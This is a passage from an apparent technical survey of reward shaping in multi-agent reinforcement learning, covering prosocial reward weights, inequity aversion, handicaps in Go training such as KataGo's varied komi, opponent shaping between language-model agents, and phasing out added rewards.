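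Agents can sometimes sustain cooperation while transferring less of their reward if they direct it to the players whose decisions it can change. Suppose three players stand in a circle, and each can either defect to gain 1 or cooperate to give the next player 3. If each player splits its transfers equally between the other two, it can keep at most 60% of its reward while still leaving everyone a reason to cooperate. If it transfers reward only to the player whose choice affects it, it can keep 75%. When cooperating instead gives 1.5 to each of the other two, targeting doesn't help, and the limit stays at 60%.

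These contracts assume that players value the payments equally and can bind themselves in advance. Kölle, Matheis and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares*, show how much the second assumption matters. They trained pairs of agents on a repeated prisoner's dilemma whose payoffs are those of the running example, halved and then lowered by 2, so the required weight is still 1/3.

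| Arrangement | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
| No sharing | Defection |
| Rewards always split equally | Cooperation |
| Rewards split equally in any round where both agents choose to share | Defection |
| Agents can swap shares in each other's future rewards | Cooperation, slowly |

Optional sharing failed because each agent chose whether to share at the same time as it chose its move. An agent that expects its partner to share and cooperate does best by keeping its own reward and defecting. Shares that agents swap carry over into later rounds, so they work more like a contract. When the agents could trade in steps of 10%, they ended up with about 60% of each other's rewards, far more than the third they needed. Even with trading, Kölle and colleagues' agents drifted towards defection before they learned to cooperate.

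Gifting adds an action that lets an agent transfer some of its reward to another. It can't sustain cooperation in the ten-round game. A gift in round ten reduces the giver's reward and influences nothing afterwards, so nobody gives one, and backward induction then rules out gifts and cooperation in every earlier round. Gifts may still influence learning. Kölle and colleagues cite earlier work in which a gift action improved cooperation during certain phases of training. They also tested a method called LIO, in which an agent learns how much reward to give by estimating how the gift will change the recipient's learning. In a game where two agents need to clean a river before apples will grow, the agent that started near the river became the cleaner and the other picked the apples. Selfish agents received very little reward in the same game.

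### Prosocial learners in stag hunts

In a stag hunt, cooperation is already an equilibrium, so prosocial weights only have to help the agents reach it. In the earlier example, with 4 for a shared stag, 3 for a hare and 0 for hunting stag alone, a selfish hunter had to be more than 75% sure that its partner would hunt stag. For a hunter that puts weight w on its partner's reward, hunting stag alone is worth 3w, since the partner still gets its hare, and taking a hare while the partner hunts stag is worth 3 - 3w. This lowers the threshold to 75% × (1 - w), which is 37.5% at w = 0.5. Any weight above 1/3 makes stag the better choice against a partner that is equally likely to hunt stag or hare.

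Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, prove that raising the weight either agent places on the other's reward enlarges the set of starting beliefs that lead both to hunt (the equilibrium's basin of attraction). If either weight is high enough, learning can settle only on joint hunting from any starting beliefs short of certainty. They caution against weights above 0.5, because an agent may then sacrifice its own reward even when that lowers the total.

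The designer may therefore need to alter only one agent, and the change can leave that agent better off even by its original reward. In experiments on a two-player stag hunt, one prosocial agent with w = 0.5 helped almost as much as two. However, one prosocial agent does not guarantee that both will hunt stag. In the example above, suppose one agent is selfish, the other has w = 0.5, and each thinks the other is 50% likely to hunt stag. At first the prosocial agent hunts stag and the selfish one hunts hare, and each adjusts its belief in response. The selfish agent will switch to stag only after its belief rises by 25 percentage points, but the prosocial agent will switch to hare after its belief falls by just 12.5. If they learn at the same speed, the prosocial agent switches first and both end up hunting hare.

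Peysakhovich and Lerer also tested groups of five. When four agents each played a stag hunt with a central fifth, making the central agent prosocial greatly improved coordination. When all five played one another, a single prosocial agent had little influence. In a third game, each agent chose an effort level from 0 to 5 and received a multiple of the group's lowest effort, minus its own effort. Coordination stayed poor even when all five were prosocial and the multiple was high, probably because everyone already shares the benefit of a higher minimum. Mixing an agent's reward equally with the group average only reduces the penalty for each unit of effort from 1 to 0.6, and effort above the group's minimum still brings no benefit.

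The last set of games required agents to learn longer sequences of moves, so it also mattered how hard the cooperative behaviour was to discover. One game gave 1 point to whoever picked a young plant, but 2 points to each agent if either waited for it to mature. A single prosocial agent helped in this game, because agents moving at random often came across mature plants. In another game, a stag chased the nearest agent and injured it unless both agents stepped on the stag at the same time. A single prosocial agent gained little, because early in training it usually met the stag alone and learned to avoid it.

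Sharing rewards also makes learning noisier. When an agent has little influence on the others, most of the variation in their rewards has nothing to do with its actions. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) adds that training every agent on the group's reward tends to produce lazy agents, which do little and still receive their share.

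In a stag hunt, agents with prosocial rewards reach an equilibrium of the original game, so selfish agents that started there would have no reason to leave. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, a prosocial weight that produces cooperation creates an equilibrium that the original game lacks. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that a lone prosocial agent in a prisoner's dilemma can be exploited, a risk discussed later with other one-sided changes.

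### Guilt and envy

In 1999, the economists Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, tried to explain why people free-ride in some experiments but cooperate in others where they can pay to punish free riders. Their answer was that some people dislike unequal outcomes. In their model of inequity aversion, a player i in a group of N has the utility

U_i = r_i - (α/(N - 1)) Σ max(r_j - r_i, 0) - (β/(N - 1)) Σ max(r_i - r_j, 0),

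where r_i is the player's own payoff and each sum runs over the other players j. The coefficient α penalises a player for receiving less than others, and β for receiving more. They are often called envy and guilt, though for a learning agent they are just two numbers in the reward function.

With two players in the running game, only the rewards for unequal outcomes change. A lone defector is 6 ahead of the lone cooperator, so the defector receives 4 - 6β and the cooperator receives -2 - 6α. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium when 4 - 6β is at most 2, which means β is at least 1/3. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium for every α and β, because a player who cooperates alone still loses at least 2. When the guilt weight β exceeds 1/3, the prisoner's dilemma therefore becomes a stag hunt.

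The table compares this with a prosocial weight of 0.5. Each number is one player's training reward for a single round.

| Alteration | Both cooperate | Cooperates alone | Defects alone | Both defect | Pure equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | -2 | 4 | 0 | Both defect |
| Prosocial weight 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Both cooperate |
| Guilt 0.5, no envy | 2 | -2 | 1 | 0 | Both cooperate, or both defect |
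| Guilt 0.5, envy 0.5 | 2 | -5 | 1 | 0 | Both cooperate, or both defect |

Guilt and a prosocial weight of the same size lower the lone defector's reward by the same amount, so both reduce greed and both thresholds are 1/3. Only the prosocial weight also reduces fear, because it gives the lone cooperator part of the defector's gain, which reduces its loss from being exploited. Guilt leaves that loss unchanged, and envy increases it.

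The two designs therefore produce different behaviour. A prosocial agent with a weight above 1/3 does best by cooperating with everyone, even a constant defector, so it is as easy to exploit as an agent with a large bonus for every cooperative move. An agent with enough guilt does best by cooperating with a cooperator and defecting against a defector. With guilt, a single round also has two equilibria with different payoffs, 2 and 0, so permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation from the first round, as it did with the last-round bonus for mutual cooperation. This makes guilt more useful than prosocial rewards for studying reciprocity.

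The disadvantage is that agents may never reach the cooperative equilibrium. With guilt and no envy, cooperating is the better reply only if the partner cooperates with a probability above 1/(3β), which is two thirds at β = 0.5. Untrained agents cooperate about half the time, so β has to exceed 2/3 before cooperation looks better at the start. Envy raises the requirement to 2/3 + α. Hughes and colleagues note that Fehr and Schmidt expect envy to be stronger than guilt in most people. Agents built to that pattern would always start out better off defecting in the running game. (Setting the coefficients from human data raises separate questions about what a result shows.)

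Agents that settle on mutual cooperation rarely meet a defector, so they may not learn to retaliate, even though retaliating would earn them a higher reward.

### Inequity aversion in longer games

The formula compares payoffs from a single round. In a game with many steps, agents collect rewards at different times, and a direct comparison would penalise an agent for picking an apple a moment before its neighbour. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare running totals that fade over time. Agent j's smoothed reward at step t is

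e_j(t) = γλ e_j(t - 1) + r_j(t),

where γ is the discount factor and λ controls how quickly past rewards fade. The envy and guilt terms use these smoothed rewards, and every agent can observe everyone's.

Smoothing makes a given coefficient much stronger, because the penalty for getting ahead returns at every later step until the lead fades. Suppose γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9 in the running example, and an agent defects alone in round one before both players cooperate for the rest of the game. Its guilt penalties add up to about 36β after discounting, so a β of about 0.055 is enough to cancel the gain of 2. An agent that defects alone in round ten is penalized only once, so the threshold is 1/3, as before. Coefficients from single-round games therefore can't be compared with those from games with smoothed rewards.

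Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents on two apple-collecting games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when fewer are left nearby, and not at all once an area is bare. In both games, agents can fine each other with a beam. Selfish agents did badly in both. The strongest results came from an envy coefficient of 5 and a guilt coefficient of 0.05.

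Guilt worked better in Cleanup, where envy did not increase cooperation. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little when all five agents had it, while envy helped much more, even when only one agent had it. Envy makes cooperation harder to reach in the running game, where an agent can punish a defector only by defecting, but agents in Harvest can fine a defector directly. An envious agent will give up some of its own reward to do this because the fine narrows the gap between its reward and the defector's, and the other agents learn from the fines not to overharvest.

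Both terms also act quickly. The damage from taking too many apples appears long afterwards, so a learner can't easily connect it with the actions that caused it. An agent that gets ahead by overharvesting receives the guilt penalty or the fines almost at once. Part of the benefit may therefore come from faster feedback, independently of any change in the equilibria.

In larger groups, designers also have to decide which other agents' rewards each agent's reward should include. Gao and Ventresca (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior*, placed agents in networks and rewarded them for the gains of selected neighbours, such as those who form a triangle with them or those who link them to a central agent. The choice of neighbours changed how often individual agents attacked others in Harvest and how much they cleaned in Cleanup.

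### When the agents are unequal

Inequity aversion treats a difference in rewards as a sign of selfish behaviour. That is reasonable when the agents are identical, but it fails when one agent earns less for the same behaviour. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two prisoners, one of whom always gets five extra years because of an earlier conviction.

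After rescaling, their example is the running game with 10 subtracted from all of player two's rewards. This offset doesn't affect the incentives of selfish players, but it greatly changes those of inequity-averse players. Player two is now behind in every outcome, so guilt never affects it, and defecting always narrows the gap by 6. Its gain from defecting therefore rises from 2 to 2 + 6α. Player one is always ahead, so its gain from defecting falls to 2 - 6β. If β is above 1/3, player one's dominant strategy is to cooperate and player two's is to defect, so the fairness terms lead player two to exploit player one in every round.

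Prosocial weights avoid this problem, since an offset to one player's rewards only adds a constant to each player's training reward. They work less well when rewards differ in scale. If player two's rewards are halved, player one needs a weight above 1/2 to cooperate, while player two needs one above only 1/5.

Demir and colleagues propose three corrections:

- **Compare each agent with its own range.** The program rescales each agent's smoothed reward so that its lowest value so far counts as 0 and its highest as 1. The fairness terms use these rescaled values, while the agent's ordinary reward stays the same. In the prisoners' example, both players then get 0.67 for mutual cooperation and 0.33 for mutual defection.
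- **Give each agent its own weight.** A multiplier strengthens or weakens the fairness terms for each agent, so that agents with more influence over the environment can face a stricter standard.
- **Use local information.** Each agent keeps an estimate of how well the others are doing. It updates the estimate when it sees them, and gets news of distant agents from those nearby.

They tested the corrections on inequity aversion and on social value orientation, a related method that penalises an agent when the ratio of the others' average reward to its own departs from a target. One test game was a ten-agent version of Harvest, in which a beam removes the agent it hits for 25 steps. The other was Coins, in which two agents of different colours earn a point for any coin they take, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, that agent loses 2 points. In the unequal versions, either some agents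 earned 0.5 points per item and others 1.5, or some agents' actions had larger effects.

In Harvest with unequal rewards, ordinary inequity aversion penalised the low earners so heavily that they stopped moving. The high earners then collected the remaining apples. Under social value orientation, both types fired equally often, but the high earners were hit more. Demir and colleagues conclude that the low earners were targeting them, because removing a richer agent reduced the reward gap. With the corrections, this difference disappeared and the apples lasted longer. In Coins with unequal rewards, selfish agents took every coin they could and earned about zero on average. Ordinary inequity aversion produced partial cooperation, and with the corrected version, both agents learned to collect only their own coins.

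These results are good evidence that the uncorrected terms can reward defection. It is less clear which correction solved the problem, because the study tested all three together. The appendices to *Fairness over Equality* list hand-set multipliers of between 4 and 13.5 for inequity aversion, while the uncorrected version had none. Some increase was needed to offset the rescaling, which in the running game shrinks a lone defector's lead from 6 to 1 and so raises the minimum guilt coefficient from 1/3 to 2. But the study didn't test larger coefficients in the uncorrected version, so stronger fairness terms could account for part of the improvement.

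The multipliers also did not always follow the stated principle. In the version of Coins where one agent's thefts made only coins of its own colour appear for a while, that agent had the smaller multiplier. Rescaling also loses a convenient property of the original formula, because the designer has to set the coefficients again for each game. If all payoffs are ten times larger, for example, the gain from defecting rises to 20 but the rescaled lead is still 1.

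## Handicaps that apply to one side only

A handicap changes the rewards, score, starting position or abilities of one side only, whereas most of the alterations described so far change every agent's reward by the same rule. Designers use handicaps mainly to keep both sides learning in contests between unequal players. In games that mix conflict with common interest, such as the running game, changing one side's reward can teach that side to let the other exploit it.

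### Why lopsided contests teach so little

If an agent earns 1 for a win and -1 for a loss but loses every game, its reward never changes, so it can't learn from the results which moves are better. The winner has the same problem, because careless moves earn it as much as good ones. Either side may drift into aimless play. This may help explain why the losing side never recovered when Bansal and colleagues always trained their simulated athletes against the newest opponent.

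Go is a good place to measure the problem. Two players take turns placing stones, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Black moves first, which is an advantage, so White receives extra points called komi. In *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (2022), White gets 7.5 points in every training game. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, model a player's chance of winning as

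p(x) = 1/(1 + e^(-β(α + x))),

where α is the player's expected lead with komi included, x is any further points added to its score, and β measures how firmly the position already settles the score. The slope of this curve is βp(1 - p). It equals 0.25β when the player wins half the time but only about 0.01β when the player wins 99% of the time. A small loss of points therefore has about 25 times less effect on the win rate in the second case, and a learner can hardly detect it.

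Morandin and colleagues liken this to the "vanishing gradient" problem, in which the signal that trains a neural network shrinks almost to nothing. They say this is why DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played poor endgame moves once it was well ahead. The formula also gives the most helpful handicap, x = -α, which cancels the player's expected lead and so makes the game even and the curve as steep as possible.

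### What a handicap can change

A handicap can change the starting position. In Go, the weaker player traditionally takes Black and places several stones before White moves, and the komi drops to 0.5. A handicap can also change the score, for example by giving one side a different komi. A third kind limits what one side can do or see, for example by capping the number of positions a program may examine before it moves or by hiding part of the board.

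The last kind of handicap changes one side's reward, which may have no effect. If every game ends in a win or a loss, doubling the weaker side's reward for winning doesn't change which moves are best, because the agent still maximises its chance of winning. If draws are possible, changing the reward for a draw can change the best move. When a win is worth 1 and a loss -1, a side that wins 40% of its attacks and loses the rest averages -0.2 by attacking, so it prefers a certain draw worth 0. If a draw is worth -0.5 to that side, it should attack. Penalties for losses and certain actions, like those Wang and Soatto added to their wargame, can also serve as reward handicaps if they apply to only one side.

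Any handicap may change how both sides should play. If the stronger side in a strategy game has to sit idle for the first five minutes, the weaker side's best plan may be to attack at once. That side will then learn a lot about early attacks and very little about the rest of the game.

### A sure lead or a gamble

Suppose a player near the end of a game can either secure a 1-point lead or take a gamble with even odds of finishing 5 points ahead or 5 behind. A handicap then takes 2 points off its final score.

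| | Sure lead of 1 | Even gamble on +5 or -5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning, no handicap | 100% | 50% |
| Chance of winning, handicap of 2 | 0% | 50% |
| Average margin, no handicap | 1 | 0 |
| Average margin, handicap of 2 | -1 | -2 |

If the player is rewarded only for winning, the handicap makes the gamble the better choice. If its reward is the margin, the safe option stays better by 1, because the handicap subtracts 2 from the reward for either option. An observer who saw only the handicapped games might conclude that the player rewarded only for winning had learned to like risk, when it had learned that a lead of 1 would lose under the handicap.

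The gamble is the better way to win when the handicap is between 1 and 5 points. Above 5, the player loses whatever it does, which recreates the problem the handicap was meant to solve.

The agent should know whether the handicap applies before it chooses how to play. Suppose the handicap applies in half of the games. An agent that knows this in each game can play safe in the ordinary games and gamble in the handicapped ones, which wins 75% of the time overall. Without that information, either choice wins 50% of the time, so the agent has no reason to learn the safe play that is right for the original game.

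Designers can also use a handicap to make an agent play for every point while rewarding it only for winning. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes how the Go program KataGo trained on a hard problem where the goal was the best possible score. The designers set the komi to KataGo's current estimate of a fair value, with a little random variation, so that a small mistake could lose the game.

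Morandin and colleagues' program can give itself an imaginary handicap while choosing a move. In its most extreme setting, it judges every position as if the game were even, which makes it try to win by as much as possible. Against the weakest test opponent, this raised its average winning margin as White from 7.5 points to about 31, with very little loss of strength. Against equal opponents, it won less often. The setting also works poorly when the program is behind, because the program then overestimates its chances. Using milder versions only when the program was already likely to win removed or limited the loss of strength.

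### Training with varied komi

An agent trained at one handicap may misjudge another. *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* (2017) notes that Go programs often played games with a komi of 6.5 using networks trained only at 7.5. A developer of DeepZenGo worked around this by scoring the program's simulated games with a komi of 5.5 and combining the results with the network's estimate, so that the program behaved as if the komi were 6.5.

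Varying the komi during training is a more general solution, but it can bring back lopsided games. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) warns that games begun with an extreme komi may be "weird, wrong and useless for training" unless the players differ in strength. Its remedy is to start some games from positions where one side is well ahead and adjust the komi until both have an even chance, which produces fair games with unusual komi values.

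Morandin and colleagues used this method on a 9-by-9 board. About a third of their training games branched off from a position in an earlier game, with the komi reset to the program's estimate of a fair value. In their previous work on a 7-by-7 board, the program could not learn to estimate the score accurately without these branches.

They then had three of their strongest networks play themselves and three weaker networks while giving up some points. The weakest opponent was still better than a strong amateur. The table shows the percentage of games the strong networks won.

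| Points given up | Against themselves | Slightly weaker opponent | Weaker opponent | Weakest opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 72% | 81% | 97% |
| 2 | 23% | 53% | 84% | 94% |
| 4 | 15% | 24% | 74% | 84% |
| 6 | 6% | 8% | 51% | 64% |
| 8 | 2% | 2% | 6% | 16% |

A handicap of 2 points makes the game roughly even against the slightly weaker opponent, and 6 points does the same against the next. The handicap has to be set quite precisely, because an error of 2 points can make a reasonable contest lopsided. Against the weakest opponent, the strong networks won most games at 6 points and few at 8.

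Handicap stones are a much coarser adjustment than komi. When the strong networks played White against the weakest opponent, the game was even at a komi of 0.5. Giving Black one more stone at the start made the game almost unwinnable for the strong networks, and komi had to rise to about 10.5 to make it even again. The extra stone was therefore worth about 10 points to these players on this small board.

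### How KataGo used handicaps

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019), which introduced KataGo, gives the fullest account of handicaps in training. The komi in each self-play game came from a normal distribution with a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 1, which rose to 10 in 5% of games. The network received the komi as an input, so it could adapt its play.

In another 5% of games, Black received free moves at the start, up to three on a full 19-by-19 board. In 90% of those games, White received enough extra komi to make up for them. Black therefore kept the full benefit of its free moves in only about one game in 200.

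Wu made these changes mainly to make KataGo useful for analysing amateur games, in which handicaps and serious mistakes are common. He thought they probably had little effect on how fast the program learned or how strong it became. He measured the value of six other techniques by removing them, but didn't do this for varied komi or handicap stones. KataGo is therefore good evidence that a program can learn to play well under many handicaps, but weak evidence that handicaps speed up learning.

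If the losing side's chance of winning stayed below 5% for five turns in a row, KataGo also used less computation on the rest of the game and kept fewer of its positions for training, down to 10% when the chance reached 0. These hopeless positions still had some value because KataGo's search aims for a better score as well as a win. On a full board, an extra point near the expected score is worth about 0.017 at the initial setting, while winning instead of losing is worth 2. In the earlier example, KataGo would still take the gamble under a handicap of 2, but the score term would still reward good moves after the winner was clear.

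A new network had to win at least half of 200 test games against the current one before it could take over self-play. Wu fixed the komi at 7.5 and turned off the handicap stones for these tests, so they were closer to the original game than the altered games used in training.

### When each side knows which is stronger

Compensating with komi keeps the game fair, so it doesn't teach a program how to catch up with a weaker player who starts ahead. *KataGo new run*, a post by KataGo's developer, lightvector, describes a later training run that included a small number of unequal games. One side could search much further ahead than the other but started with a disadvantage in stones or points. Both sides used the same network, with an added input indicating which side was stronger.

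The stronger side learned to complicate the game, because the weaker side was more likely to make mistakes in complicated positions, while the weaker side learned to play solidly and keep the position simple. KataGo had previously begun games with large handicaps by invading all four corners. It stopped doing so, although it still favored the same corner move in even games. The developer guessed that the invasions settled the position too early and made the game too easy for a weaker opponent.

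This was the intended result, but it changed what the program's evaluations meant. They normally predict the result if two equal players continue from the current position, but in the new mode they assume a strong player against a weak one. A player who wanted to use the new mode to review his handicap games decided that the ordinary version would assess the score more fairly. lightvector had used the new network for only a few days and gave no win rates, so it isn't clear how much stronger the new style was.

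### One prosocial agent in the running game

A handicapped Go player still wants to win, but changing one agent's reward in a prisoner's dilemma can remove its reason to protect its own score. Suppose one agent in the running example has a prosocial weight of 1/2 and the other is selfish. The first agent's weight is above the threshold of 1/3, so it cooperates in every round while its partner defects.

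| Agents with a weight of 1/2 | Equilibrium play | Scores in the original game |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Both defect | 0 and 0 |
| One | The prosocial agent cooperates and the selfish one defects | -20 and 40 |
| Both | Both cooperate | 20 and 20 |

The prosocial agent's training reward is the average of its own score, -20, and the other agent's, 40. This comes to 10, while defecting would bring it 0, so a designer who watches only the training reward will think the agent is doing well. Total welfare also rises from 0 to 20, which looks like progress towards the 40 of mutual cooperation, although the prosocial agent is worse off than if both had defected. The designer needs to record each agent's score in the original game separately.

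Giving one agent a bonus of 3 for mutual cooperation would not expose it in this way, because it would still do best to defect against a defector. But its selfish partner would still defect in round ten, so by backward induction both would defect in every round. Neither one-sided change makes mutual cooperation a subgame-perfect outcome of the ten-round game.

### One-sided changes with language models

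Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) ran into the same problem in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, which studies whether one language model can learn to influence what another learns (opponent shaping). Both players were copies of Gemma 2, a small open model with about 2 billion parameters, and made each move by producing a single letter.

The ordinary learner saw the rules and the previous round's moves, and updated its policy after every 20-round episode. The shaper also saw a running count of all the outcomes. It updated only after five episodes, to maximise its total reward over all of them, so it could benefit from changing how its opponent played in later episodes. After training, each pair played 100 games.

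Garcia Segura and colleagues found that the shaper learned to exploit its opponent in their prisoner's dilemma, which has payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. They then looked for a reward that would make it cooperative. They considered paying it the sum of both players' payoffs, but report in a footnote that this moved the equilibrium to one where the shaper cooperates and its opponent defects. They give no data for this variant, but the result follows from the payoffs. Against a cooperator, the shaper would receive 6 for cooperating and 4 for defecting. Against a defector, it would receive 4 for cooperating and 2 for defecting. Cooperation is therefore dominant for the shaper, while defection is still dominant for its opponent. The sum is twice the reward of an agent with a weight of 1/2, so the incentives are the same as in the running game.

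Instead, they raised only the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation, from 3 to 6. The table shows the average reward per round, and its last column lists the shaper's reward first.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | A shaper and an ordinary learner |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 and 1.00 | 3.96 and 0.10 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with the shaper's bonus | 1.00 and 1.00 | 5.88 and 2.86 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 and 1.30 | 3.96 and 3.96 |

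With the bonus, every run ended in mutual cooperation. About half of the shaper's 5.88 is the bonus itself, so by the original payoffs the two players did about equally well. The bonus alone does not explain the result, because mutual defection is still the only equilibrium of a single round. The shaper also had to teach its opponent to cooperate, and the bonus gave it a reason to do that instead of exploiting it. (The shaper's learning rate and some other training settings also differed between the two versions.)

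In the stag hunt, neither player's reward function changed. A shared stag was worth 4 to each player, a lone stag hunter got 0, and a hare was worth 3 if the other player hunted stag and 1 if both hunted hare. Two ordinary learners settled on hare in 90% of runs, but with a shaper, both players ended up hunting stag in every run. Peysakhovich and Lerer had similar success by making one agent prosocial in a stag hunt, where cooperation is already an equilibrium.

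The shaper had more information than its opponent as well as a longer horizon, so Garcia Segura and colleagues tested the effect of the extra information separately. They gave one of two ordinary learners a count of the outcomes so far in the current episode. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players still defected. In the game of chicken, where each player wants to drive straight while the other swerves, the better-informed player seemed to benefit, averaging 2.60 to its opponent's 1.38. But when they changed the letters that stood for the opponent's moves, the better-informed player averaged 1.00 and its opponent 3.00. The letters affected how often the untrained model chose each move, and this starting tendency, rather than the extra information, had decided which player gave way.

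## Randomising or phasing out the added reward

Agents that still receive an added reward are playing a different game from the original, so their behaviour is only indirect evidence about the original. A designer can get more direct evidence by using the added reward temporarily and then judging the agents under the original payoffs. One way is to phase out, or anneal, the added reward by shrinking it to zero during training. Another is to train the agents under many randomly chosen rewards, so that they don't depend on any one of them.

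### Shrinking the added reward to zero

In a phase-out, an agent receives r + cf, where r is the original reward, f is the added reward and c falls from 1 to 0 on a schedule. In the running example, suppose the designer starts with a bonus of 3 for each cooperative move and lowers it linearly to 0 over 300 training updates. Cooperation is dominant for the first 100 updates, while the bonus is above 2. After that, defection is dominant, even though the agents still receive a smaller bonus for another 200 updates. A prosocial weight that falls from 1/2 to 0 on the same schedule also crosses its threshold of 1/3 after 100 updates.

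Once c reaches 0, the agents are learning in the original game. Behaviour can then last under further training only if it is an equilibrium of that game, because otherwise some agent would gain by changing its behaviour, and a working learner should eventually discover this. Cooperation should therefore disappear in the ten-round running example, but how depends on what the agents have learned. If they reciprocate, they first gain by defecting in round ten, and defection then spreads to earlier rounds, as in backward induction. If they cooperate unconditionally, which a bonus for every cooperative move encourages, nothing deters defection in any round, so cooperation could collapse in all ten at once.

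A slower schedule only delays this outcome. Cooperation measured just after the bonus reaches 0 may be behaviour that the agents haven't yet unlearned. The designer should keep training under the original rewards for at least as long as agents trained without the bonus take to settle on defection.

In a stag hunt, cooperation can survive the removal of the added reward. In the earlier example, hunting stag remains the better choice as long as the partner does so more than 75% of the time. The designer should therefore keep the added reward until both agents hunt stag well over 75% of the time, counting their exploratory moves.

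The direction of the schedule matters too. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) starts with selfish agents and gradually raises the share of reward they exchange to find the threshold at which they begin to act collectively. In the running game, the threshold is 1/3 whether the weight is rising or falling. In the stag hunt, agents that already hunt stag continue to do so even at a weight of 0. But if they start out hunting hare and try stag only 5% of the time, stag doesn't become the better choice until the weight exceeds about 0.93. A threshold found by raising the weight can therefore greatly overstate how much sharing is needed to maintain cooperation.

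Phasing out the added reward also offers less protection in games than in single-agent tasks. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, describe a single-agent method called PIES that gradually lowers the weight on a shaping reward to zero. This preserves the optimal policy, but the agent trains without the shaping for part of the time. In a game, the same approach restores the original set of equilibria, but the equilibrium the agents reach may still depend on the earlier shaping reward.

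### Switching off the incentives

*Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) tested what happens when the added reward stops abruptly. Two simple learners played single-round games while a third program, the planning agent, could raise or lower each learner's payoff by up to 3 points. It chose these amounts to raise total welfare, by estimating how they would change the learners' next update. The learners cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma, a game of chicken and a stag hunt with the planning agent, but in none of these games without it.

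Baumann and colleagues then switched the planning agent off after 4,000 episodes and continued for another 4,000. Cooperation lasted in the stag hunt. In the other two games, one or both learners went back to defecting because, as *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) explains, mutual cooperation was not an equilibrium. This matches theory, although single-round games cannot show whether cooperation unravels from the last round.

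The experiment also shows why a designer shouldn't judge a phase-out by the rewards the agents receive. At first the planning agent gave the learners extra reward for cooperating. Once they cooperated most of the time, punishing defection changed their rewards less in total than rewarding cooperation did, and the planning agent stopped rewarding mutual cooperation. The total change then approached 0 because the learners rarely defected. They would still have been punished for defecting, so they were still not playing the original game.

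### A fading reward for basic skills

Bansal and colleagues used a phase-out for a different purpose, to help simulated athletes learn basic movement. The athletes earned 1,000 for winning, but an untrained body that moves at random can hardly walk, let alone win, so they also received an exploration reward at every step for skills such as standing upright or moving towards the goal. The exploration reward had a weight of α and the reward for the result had a weight of 1 - α, with α falling linearly from 1 to 0.

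The fade took 500 training iterations in three of the contests and 1,000 in the penalty shootout. Each iteration used 409,600 samples, so 500 iterations took about 205 million, typically only 10–15% of training. The agents learned from the competition reward alone for the rest of training, which gave them plenty of time to adjust to it. *CompetEvo* (2024) later used the same straight-line schedule to train simulated fighters.

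To test whether fading out the added reward mattered, Bansal and colleagues trained other agents on the sum of both rewards throughout. In matches of 800 games at various points in training, agents with the faded reward beat them by a clear margin. In sumo wrestling, the agents with the permanent reward learned only to stand and move towards the centre of the ring. This is unsurprising, since a humanoid earned 5 for each step it stayed upright, so 200 steps of standing earned as much as a win before discounting. In the shootout, the defender learned to stand but not to defend, and the kicker carried the ball towards the goal with its body.

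This is good evidence for removing a temporary reward in a contest, but it doesn't suggest that a phase-out can preserve cooperation in the running example. Walking and standing help an agent win, so it has a reason to keep doing them after the exploration reward is gone, whereas a selfish player has no such reason to cooperate in round ten.

### Losing an equilibrium during further training

Behaviour may not last even if it is an equilibrium. In *After Cooperation Is Learned*, Hao, Yue and colleagues (2026) continued to train agents that already cooperated. They used two games. One was a two-agent game of producing and exchanging goods, in which cooperation was profitable and self-interested agents could sustain it. The other was a small version of Cleanup. The researchers counted cooperation as lost when a pair of agents failed five tests in a row.

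Many learning algorithms include a critic, which estimates the value of each state and often shares part of its neural network with the policy. Hao and colleagues multiplied all the training rewards by a positive constant, which leaves the equilibria unchanged but makes the critic's errors larger. In their main experiments, when the critic could alter the shared part of the network, cooperation became more fragile as the rewards grew. Cooperation was much more robust when they blocked those changes, and agents without a critic always kept cooperating. With other optimiser settings, either every version kept cooperating or even agents without a critic failed to.

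They did not test withdrawing an added reward, but a phase-out also changes the size of the rewards that the critic has to predict. Behaviour must be an equilibrium of the original game to last after a phase-out, but that isn't sufficient. If stag hunters stop cooperating, the cause may be the learning algorithm.

### Randomised social preferences

Baker randomised the rewards instead of fading them. His method, randomised uncertain social preferences (RUSP), gives agents new prosocial weights in every episode and only partial information about those weights. The weights form a reward-sharing matrix T. Each row lists the weights that one agent's training reward places on its own reward and on every other agent's.

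At the start of an episode, the program randomly divides the agents into groups of one or more. Within a group, it draws each weight uniformly between 0 and 1 and rescales each row to sum to 1. Weights between groups are 0. With two agents, half of the episodes are therefore selfish. In the other half, each agent has a 75% chance of a weight above the running game's threshold of 1/3.

Each agent sees a noisy copy of the matrix T, in which every entry is the true value plus a random error. The agent also sees how large an error to expect in each entry. The program draws that size separately for every agent and entry, between 0 and σ_max, so one agent may know almost exactly how much the pair share while the other has little idea.

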